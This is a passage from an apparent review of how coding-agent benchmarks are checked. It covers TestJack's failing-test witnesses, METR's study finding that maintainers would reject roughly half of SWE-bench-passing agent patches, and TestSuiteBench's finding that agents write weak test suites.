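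It therefore makes sense to repair the tasks first, as Dan and colleagues did for SWE-bench Pro, and then look for false passes. TestJack's rejected tests can help with the repair. By its rule, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks have at least one requirement that most models missed and the task text never states. Each of those tests shows where adding a sentence to the text would make the requirement explicit.

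### A failing test and an argument

Like a critic's objection, a witness is a claim that a program breaks a requirement, but part of that claim can be settled by running a test. The test shows what the program does, so people can only disagree about whether the text requires something else.

TestJack would have dropped the critic's false complaint about *The Tournament* at once, because a test that expected the right answer would have passed. In *Blocked Points*, running a reference solution would have given the judge the right answer it lacked.

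A witness can also be reused on other programs, whereas an argument about one program has to be made again for the next. The four tests from the cookie audits exposed errors in more than four times as many programs as the agent had examined to write them. The benchmark's maintainers could add these tests to the official suite.

One advantage of arguments is that debaters can use them to challenge the reference, as they did with their reading of task 120. TestJack would have discarded a test based on that reading. Debate might also help at TestJack's last step, where a single model decides whether the text justifies a test, because that question is about the meaning of words and can't be answered by running a program. None of these studies tried debate at that step.

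### What maintainers want beyond the tests

Even tests that covered every written requirement would miss part of what a project's developers want. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review patches as if agents had submitted them for inclusion. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified. ("PR" stands for pull request, and "main" is the official version of the code.) The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

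Maintainers are not always consistent, so the researchers also had them review human-written patches as a baseline. If maintainers approved only 80% of good human patches on a second look, and 40% of the agents' patches, a fair comparison would put the agents at half the human standard. The "roughly half" figure already includes this kind of adjustment.

A summary of the study, daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, lists poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure to do the main job as reasons for rejection. Tests could in principle catch the last two, and The Decoder emphasises that many rejections were for faults in function, not style. But inputs and expected outputs cannot express whether code is easy to read or fits the way the rest of the project works, so a benchmark that runs tests will miss this part of the task intent however good the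 tests are.

METR's figure of one half is much larger than PatchDiff's 11% because it counts patches that a maintainer would send back, including some that behave correctly. Programmers on real projects can improve a patch after it is sent back, but the agents could not, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The sample was also small, with four maintainers and 296 patches.

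### Whether agents can write the tests themselves

One remedy for weak fixed test suites is to have agents write new ones. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) examined how well agents do this for whole programs. It contains 165 applications, each with a detailed specification, a working program, a reference test suite and a set of mutants. Each mutant violates a single requirement, and a good test suite should fail it.

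The researchers took unusual care to match the specifications to the tests. They drafted each specification from an existing test suite, then had models write programs and tests from it. When something went wrong, they determined whether the specification was the cause and, if so, corrected it. Missing a planted fault in this benchmark is therefore more clearly the agent's error than missing an unstated requirement in SWE-bench.

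The six agents in the study could write programs from specifications that they could not write good tests for. Tests can be harder to write than programs, even though they are usually shorter, because a tester has to think of all the ways to break a requirement, and a programmer can meet it without doing so.

TestJack's results support the same conclusion. The tests that its agent wrote from the task alone, before seeing any submission, caught only 13.4% of the programs that the full audit refuted. SWE-ABS caught 9.9% of the same programs, even though it had the gold patch to work from. Agents found most of the faults only when they could examine a particular program for errors. For now, generated tests are more useful as additions to an existing suite, checked against a reference and against the text, than as a replacement for it.
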